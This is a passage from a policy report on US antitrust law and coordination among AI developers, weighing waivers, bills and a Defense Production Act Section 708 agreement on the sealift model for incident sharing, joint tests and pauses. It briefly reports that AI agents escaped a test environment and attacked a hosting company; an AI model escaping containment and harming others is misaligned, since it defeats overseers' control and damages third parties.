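Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Miller (2026) describes them as endorsing "variations" on the proposal. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. OpenAI can keep that promise without an agreement with anyone else.

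Three days after the essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he compared this to airlines helping one another with safety. OpenAI apparently did not think this work had to wait for a waiver. But airlines share safety information without agreeing to run fewer flights, so the comparison does not support a joint slowdown.

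On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The suit relies largely on the statements of September 12. It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

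According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and may ask the government for regulation. They therefore have to prove that the developers made a deal with each other. Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a deal, because a chief executive can endorse an idea without promising rivals anything. Private messages about what each company would do next could make the case much stronger. It is unclear how far the case had progressed by December.

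The White House took a different approach from the one Amodei had requested. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam's *United States* lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

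Each company can carry out those measures alone, so the accord creates little need for antitrust protection. The accord would probably not provide much protection either, because informal government approval gives competitors no immunity under *Socony-Vacuum*.

### Why antitrust officials are skeptical

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to an article on Mondaq. He meant that established companies were asking for barriers against new competitors. If the leading developers slowed down together, newcomers would have a chance to catch up, but regulation could prevent that, especially if it required tests that only large companies could afford. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share this concern.

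Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more open to discussion. On September 17 he said that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than a waiver for certain conversations.

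Two officials from the previous administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous or untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who cleared the current VISA and VTA texts when he ran the Antitrust Division, said companies can deliver safe products without coordinating. In his view, legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

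Kanter's argument is convincing for most information sharing and joint testing, though it gives company lawyers little certainty. It does not rebut the case for a joint slowdown, which is that a careful developer loses its lead if it slows down alone. Khan's argument has the same gap. Product laws can punish a company that sells something dangerous, but they do not help developers that want more time for testing and fear losing customers.

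The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether developers can slow down alone without losing too much ground to rivals. OpenAI paused some training on its own after AI agents it was testing escaped their controls in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That shows a leading developer can pause without a deal, at least after a serious incident. It is weaker evidence about a long pause, which would set a developer back far more if rivals kept going.

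### What existing law offers

Developers can already use several legal tools, though none of them would clearly protect a joint slowdown.

| Tool | What it offers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, and lower damages | Requires a contract; excludes limits on supplying products |
| Justice Department business review | The department's view of a specific proposal | Can take months; does not bind private plaintiffs |
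| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance about sharing technical threat data | Does not bind private plaintiffs; does not settle questions about pace or release dates |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | A statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat data and helping with defense | Covers cybersecurity only |

The 1993 law would suit a joint testing project. Developers could sign a contract to design tests together, then notify the Justice Department and the FTC. If subscribers later proved an antitrust violation that cost them $10 million, the companies could owe that amount instead of the usual triple damages of $30 million. But researchers who want to warn a rival right away about a new weakness will seldom have a suitable contract in place.

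A business review would work better for a standing program than for an emergency. The developers would describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond. A favorable answer would make a federal case unlikely, and a court might find its reasoning persuasive, but subscribers could still sue.

Guidance can lead to legislation, as it did with cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed a law that turned much of the agencies' position into an exemption. Felstead thinks this 2015 law might already cover some AI research. It would more easily cover a warning that hackers are using a model to break into hospitals than a warning that the model can design a biological virus. The law was originally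 due to expire on September 30, 2025, and it is unclear whether Congress has kept it in force through December 2026.

### Guidance and bills up to December 2026

In 2000, the agencies issued general guidelines on cooperation among competitors. These included "safety zones" for arrangements that were unlikely to do harm, such as those among companies with no more than 20 percent of a market. The largest AI developers would probably have been too big to qualify. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and in 2026 asked for comments on a replacement.

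It is unclear whether they have issued one. In September, Woodward said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated the need for clearer guidance on safety cooperation as an open question. The Justice Department announced AI guidance on December 3, but it concerns how prosecutors judge companies' compliance programs, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

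In June, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed an antitrust exemption for sharing information and for coordinated delays. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) lists the risks the exemption would cover, including weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure, theft of models and loss of human control over AI. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce such a risk.

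Before a coordinated delay, they would also have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing, but they would not need approval. Either could ask a court to stop them if it found they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. Section 708, by contrast, requires the Attorney General's clearance in advance and active government supervision.

The amendment exempts companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but does not expressly exempt the delay itself. A court would probably read the exemption as covering the delay too, since the notice must describe the proposed restriction, but a plaintiff could still argue that Congress had protected only the planning.

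On July 23 Latta and Representative George Whitesides introduced a similar bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, with Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks. Just Security reports that under this version a court could stop even a good-faith effort if it was likely to increase the risks it was meant to reduce. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether that exemption survived or whether Congress has acted on the July bill.

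Other bills would avoid much of the antitrust problem by requiring safety measures. Tam describes bipartisan proposals, none of which had become law, for independent audits, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. If Congress required every developer to pause after a failed test, as in the strictest version of the Alaga–Schuett scheme, the companies would not need to agree among themselves to pause.

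## Could a standing agreement of this kind govern AI safety coordination?

Section 708 could probably support an agreement among AI developers to share safety information and test one another's models. It is much less suited to an agreed pause.

The idea of using Section 708 for AI predates Amodei's request for a waiver by about two years. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws that could help the government oversee advanced AI before Congress acted. They argued that Section 708 could allow the cooperation on safety that developers had avoided for fear of antitrust enforcement. Developers could share information about dangerous capabilities, do joint safety research and follow common standards. They could also agree to pause, or to limit how fast their training runs grew. Bullock and colleagues thought this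 might amount to a voluntary form of licensing.

Their one-paragraph case for Section 708 leaves open who would sponsor the agreement, what would trigger a pause and why developers would stay in. The developers have since asked instead for either a waiver for certain conversations or a broad exemption. It is unclear whether any of them has asked an agency to sponsor a Section 708 agreement, although Mondaq advises companies in defense-related industries to alert possible sponsors to conditions that might justify one.

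Section 708 is already law, and unlike a Justice Department waiver, it would also help developers defend against private and state antitrust claims. From here on, the comparison with sealift, including the sketch of an AI agreement, is this report's own analysis except where a source is cited.

A sponsor would first have to find that there may be a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs, and lawyers disagree about how far the Defense Production Act reaches into AI. The broad reading relies on the Act's definition of national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, concluded that the Act applies to AI, and AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) notes that President Biden used it during a baby formula shortage. Biden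 also relied on Title VII, the part of the Act that contains Section 708, when he ordered developers to report safety test results in 2023. Trump rescinded that order, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks the order makes it harder to argue that the Act does not reach AI at all. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, read the Act narrowly. They give Title VII a modest, mainly administrative role and see little connection between vetting AI models and any specific defense effort. Rozenshtein adds that courts distrust agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. These last two arguments are about forcing companies to act, so they have less weight against an agreement that companies choose to join. The broad reading seems stronger for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and weaker for a general concern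 that AI is advancing too fast.

### An AI agreement on the sealift pattern

The Commerce Department would be the most suitable sponsor. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. A 2012 executive order makes the department responsible under the Act for materials, services and facilities that no other department covers, and extends the Section 708 power to agencies with such responsibilities. The Secretary of Commerce also holds a Senate-confirmed office, as Section 708 requires. CAISI could run the tests and meetings but not sponsor the agreement, because its head does not hold such an office.

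Commerce should still ask the Department of Homeland Security to support its finding in writing. As Baker explains, the same order has Homeland Security decide which programs outside the military and energy promote the national defense. That rule governs priority contracts, not voluntary agreements, but a finding that both departments supported would be harder to challenge in court.

The Defense Department would be an awkward sponsor. According to AP, Defense officials warned Anthropic in February 2026 that they might invoke the Act to use its models more broadly without its consent. A developer might hesitate to describe its models' weaknesses to a department that had threatened to use the same law against it. Having Commerce sponsor the agreement would only partly remove that worry, since both departments answer to the President.

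| Feature | VISA and the VTA | Possible AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | MARAD, with USTRANSCOM as the customer | Commerce Department, with CAISI running the tests |
| Membership | Any carrier that meets the published conditions | Any developer that meets published conditions, with no fee |
| Planning forum | Officials co-chair every meeting | Commerce and Homeland Security co-chair; antitrust officials may attend |
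| Separate approval | Carrier Coordination Agreements under VISA | Separate plans of action for joint tests and for pauses |
| Standby | Carriers plan while their ships stay in normal trade | Developers plan and run drills while they keep releasing models |
| Trigger | USTRANSCOM's commander acts with the Secretary of Defense's approval | The Secretary of Commerce acts after CAISI confirms a failed test |
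| Records | Members keep them for five years | The same, plus the VTA's limits on direct exchange |
| Term | Five years, renewable | Five years for the agreement, one year for each plan |

The most useful practice to borrow is that carriers and officials agree on their obligations before a war, when nobody knows whose ships the military will need. AI developers could likewise agree on tests and thresholds before anyone knows whose model will fail. Once a model has failed, its developer has a reason to call the test unfair, and rival developers have a reason to defend the test.

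VISA's stages would also transfer well. In Stage I, CAISI would tell members which test a model had failed, and each would run that test on its own models. In Stage II, any member whose model failed would stop work on that model. In Stage III, members would also stop work on similar models that had not failed. Before activating a stage, Commerce would ask for volunteers, as USTRANSCOM does. Officials could handle many dangers without reaching Stage III, which carries most of the antitrust risk.

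AI developers could use the VTA's proportional formula to divide the computing time needed for testing. Suppose three developers have 50, 30 and 20 percent of the members' combined computing power, and a testing program needs 10,000 hours on advanced chips. They would supply 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 hours. The formula would not work for a pause, because stopping 30 percent of a dangerous project would not make the rest safe.

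### Sharing an incident

Such an agreement might help AI developers share information quickly after incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 AI agents escaped OpenAI's closed test environment, and that about 95 percent of them ran on an internal research model. Other developers test agents in similar environments, so they would want to know how these agents got out.

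Under the sketched agreement, OpenAI would first report to CAISI alone. The Section 708 rules allow this without the usual meeting procedures. CAISI would remove anything about customers or release plans and send the technical details to every member. If developers then needed to discuss a fix, an official would join their call.

Requiring an official to attend, and advance approval for each meeting, could slow coordination. Just Security emphasizes that researchers need to collaborate flexibly and on short timelines. CAISI could open a permanent channel and keep an official on duty, as emergency services do, but it is unclear whether one standing approval would satisfy rules written for scheduled meetings.

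The bigger legal difficulty is that developers may not need the protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a useful model for sharing technical threats and weaknesses under existing law. If similar new guidance would be enough, the Attorney General should refuse to clear an agreement that covers only incidents.

ProMarket, by contrast, warns that a private alliance of technology companies sharing sensitive security information without government oversight could violate the Sherman Act. Having government officials in the forum would reduce that risk. The officials could also admit developers that a private group excludes. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, does not include SpaceXAI or any startups, according to Just Security.

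### Testing models before release

Government testing of unreleased models does not depend on Section 708, because each developer can deal with CAISI separately and rivals learn nothing from one another. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, large developers agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI examine their models before release, although officials do not block releases.

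A Section 708 agreement would matter if rivals tested one another's unreleased models. OpenAI's researchers might find a weakness in an Anthropic model that neither Anthropic nor CAISI had thought to look for. Under a plan of action for joint tests, the researchers could work at a CAISI site and report only to CAISI and Anthropic. The plan could also bar them from taking part in OpenAI's product and pricing decisions for several months. The July 2026 bill on AI security collaboration would similarly require companies to limit other uses of what they learn.

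The Attorney General would have to ask whether CAISI or an independent evaluator could do the work instead of rival companies. Often they could, with less risk to competition, so the plan should call in rivals only for tests that need expertise CAISI and independent evaluators lack. This would keep the exchange between rivals small and make the Attorney General's finding easier to defend.

Agreeing on how long to test raises a harder question. An executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review before release, and Just Security suggests that several developers might want to give the government longer but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone. Suppose two developers finish models on March 1 and March 20 and agree to wait 90 days instead of 30. The models would be released on May 30 and June 18. Each would reach customers 60 days later than under the 30-day review,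 but the first developer would keep its 19-day lead.

A fixed wait therefore preserves some competition, but customers lose two months' use of each model. The longer wait should need its own approval because it delays products, even if the Attorney General has already cleared the joint tests. Carriers face a similar second step when they want to go beyond joint planning and share ships or terminals.

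### Pausing after a failed test

Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It repeats the test and gets the same result. The developer stops work on the model, and the other members test their own. Two more models fail, and Commerce activates Stage II, which requires their developers to stop as well. A fourth developer's model passes, but a planned upgrade would probably give it the same capability.

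The Secretary of Commerce now has to decide whether to activate Stage III and stop the fourth developer too. If the Attorney General had already cleared a plan for this, the developers would have a good defense, provided they followed the plan and officials actively supervised them. Subscribers who sued over the delay could still try to prove that the developers' purpose was to violate antitrust law, using evidence such as emails celebrating a rival's lost launch.

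Anthropic, as quoted by Felstead, wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." The sketch gives all three jobs to officials, but they would still have to write the details in advance. Carriers face the same difficulty with Carrier Coordination Agreements, but it is greater here. A plan that stopped "similar models" would leave the most important question, which models count as similar, until after the test. Naming every model in the plan would avoid this, but the list would soon be out of date.

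The plan would also have to specify what developers would stop doing. If they delayed releases but continued their research, the fourth developer could use the time to overtake the others. Stopping both would be fairer because developers would keep roughly the same order, but it would restrict competition much more broadly and so be harder to clear.

A time limit on Stage III would help, such as ending it after 60 days unless the Secretary renewed it and published a reason. Even then, the Attorney General would have to explain why the first two stages were not enough and why Congress could not simply require the pause.

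### Restricting supply under a law about producing more

Section 708's official heading covers "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply," and an AI pause would not expand supply in any ordinary sense. The government has used the section to get more ships, medical supplies and nuclear fuel, and now wants to use it to get more munitions. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, spoke cheerfully of letting suppliers "essentially collude." He could do so because he wanted them to solve supply problems together, and his department would be buying the weapons.

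Section 708 allows agreements that "help provide for the national defense." Courts may use the section's heading to interpret unclear text but not to override clear text, so the heading does not settle the matter. The heading also lists preparedness separately. The Mercatus Center describes these agreements as a way for industries to prepare for a future crisis, which fairly describes incident sharing and planned tests.

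Bullock and colleagues answered a related objection about Section 705, which lets the government collect information from companies. The objection was that a law about production cannot support safety rules that restrict it. They replied that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as molding or machining. This argument works well for joint tests but is weaker for a pause, because companies that agree to stop production are not improving a product the way a carmaker does when it tests its brakes.

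David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, goes further. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful as ancillary restraints (limits that a legitimate joint project needs). His argument has some force, because a disaster could destroy far more production than a two-month pause would. But the developers would have to show that the pause was likely to prevent the disaster and that a narrower limit was not.

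Sealift is also partly similar to a pause, because civilian shippers lose space and may pay more when the military takes a container ship. Section 708 therefore already allows agreements that leave some customers worse off for the national defense. But the ship then carries cargo for the military, which can count the containers and challenge the bill, while nobody buys the models that developers hold back in a pause.

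The government could change this by contracting in advance for the developers' computing power. During a pause, it would pay them to use their training chips for safety tests and repairs to their models instead. This contract would resemble VISA's contingency contracts and would expand the supply of something the government wanted. It could also be very expensive, and the public might object to paying companies to fix their own products.

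### Counting ships and measuring models

MARAD can list every large U.S.-flag cargo ship, and an officer at a port can see whether the promised ship has arrived. AI developers and officials have no checks as simple as these. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed AI framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. It notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating cyber and biological capabilities, loss of control, or AI systems that improve themselves. The framework would have CAISI develop the methods later with the companies it will measure.

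Definitions can also take years. According to the institute, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the government had not settled on a definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report. The AI agreement would need at least a working definition before members could share incidents consistently, and a much more precise one before a failed test could stop a product.

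An agreement on incidents or tests could still work if two methods gave different results, because CAISI could report both. But a pause requires a yes-or-no decision, and a false alarm could delay several companies' products for months. A test that missed a danger would be worse, because members might treat a pass as proof that it was safe to continue.

Officials would also have to check that members had stopped. The independent evaluators Amodei proposed could notice a large training run or a team working on the forbidden model, but they would be less likely to catch research on a small model that a developer could scale up as soon as the pause ended.

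The limit on the growth of training runs that Bullock and colleagues suggested might be easier to supervise than a ban on dangerous models, because computing power is easier to measure than capability. But it would target the danger less accurately, because a new method can produce a more capable model with the same number of chips.

### What would hold developers in

AI developers look more like the Jones Act tanker owners, who have stayed out of the VTA, than like carriers that depend on military freight. The developers have large commercial markets and can sell to the government without joining an agreement.

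Unlike tanker owners, developers would gain the assurance that their rivals would stop too. There is some demand for it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition for an international system that could slow development.

That reward is fragile because if one leading developer leaves a pause, the others have to choose between leaving too and falling behind. A carrier's departure from VISA does less damage, since the military loses some capacity but can still use the other members' ships. A developer is also most likely to leave when it thinks it is close to a breakthrough, which may be when a pause matters most.

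An AI agreement could borrow two rules from sealift. A VISA member must finish work under an activated contract even if it leaves, so a company leaving the AI agreement could be required to complete any pause already under way. Operators that take a shipping subsidy must stay in VISA for their contract's original term, and the government could attach a similar condition to its AI contracts or to money for computing facilities. Bullock and colleagues suggested attaching conditions to payments under Title III of the Act, which funds industrial capacity, to help track or license AI.

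A large developer would probably need substantial federal money to make up for a delayed product. That money could also make membership less voluntary, especially after the Defense Department's threat to Anthropic. Companies need much less incentive to share incidents, since each gives up little and gets warnings from the others.

### Models change faster than agreements

The tanker agreement took three years to revise, and a group of AI models could be obsolete long before a process like that ended. The nuclear consortium got its first clearance in under seven months, which is more encouraging.

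Much of the delay would matter only once. Commerce could put membership, meetings and records in the main agreement, which might work for five years. It could put tests and thresholds in shorter plans and review them every year or after a major new model. But the Attorney General would have to clear each plan, so the plans could still lag behind the models. Officials could keep up if they were allowed to change the thresholds without another review, but then the Attorney General would have approved an agreement without knowing what it would later restrict.

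With an annual review, developers would also lose their protection for new joint work if the Justice Department missed the deadline, and they would have to stop that work or take the usual antitrust risk. Incident sharing would fit better in the five-year main agreement because prompt warnings matter.

### Developers and laws outside the United States

A domestic agreement could include foreign developers with American subsidiaries, as VISA does with the Maersk group, but it could do little about those that did not join. Fudan University, in China, concludes from Anthropic's conditions for a pause that both the United States and China would have to take part in one.

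Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that similar capabilities now emerge abroad four to six months after American models have them, according to Just Security. By that estimate, a 60-day domestic pause would use up a third to half of the American lead if foreign developers kept going. This is a strong argument against a long domestic pause, though a shorter one might still give hospitals and banks time to repair their systems. Incident sharing and joint tests depend less on Chinese participation than a pause does, because they make American models safer whatever others do.

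Section 708 would not protect members from foreign competition law either. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, after working together on emissions technology, they agreed not to clean emissions beyond what the law required. AI developers would have a different purpose, which is to make products safer, but they would repeat the carmakers' mistake if they agreed to test only as much as a common standard required. The plan should set a minimum and leave each developer free to do more.

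US policy may also prevent joint tests of unreleased models with foreign governments. In October 2026, the Trump administration had still not published its framework for advanced models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed as unanswered whether the framework barred developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an evaluator in London could not examine the same unreleased model as CAISI.

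### Would it be a cartel with a government sponsor?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using the request for an antitrust exemption as a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver."

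Open entry would partly answer Gomez's objection. Cohere could join on published terms, attend the meetings and argue against a test that only the largest companies could afford, though it might still have fewer experts to send than Google. Officials could make membership more useful to small developers by paying for their tests and by requiring that no plan take effect on the votes of the largest members alone.

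The VTA's limits on direct exchange would help too, and antitrust lawyers could stop a conversation that turned to prices or launch dates. Mondaq also recommends that companies keep cooperation narrow and continue to make their own decisions. The Attorney General must report to Congress and the President each year on a Section 708 agreement and its effects, which would give outsiders a regular chance to ask what members had done.

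These safeguards would largely answer the cartel objection to incident sharing, and to joint tests if CAISI controlled the results. Members would still compete on price, quality and release dates. There is little sign that antitrust officials attend VISA's meetings, so the AI agreement should require them to attend, not merely allow it.

The same safeguards protect competition much less in a Stage III pause. They can stop members from using a meeting to arrange an unauthorized restriction, but in a pause the harm to competition comes from the restriction that officials have authorized. Open entry does not solve this, because the pause may fail if important developers stay out, and customers cannot get a newer model elsewhere if all of them join.

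Officials could reduce the damage with a short time limit, a public explanation and a trigger outside the members' control. Even so, Congress should decide how long an entire industry stops competing on its most important products, not the Secretary of Commerce acting with the consent of the companies that might gain from the delay.
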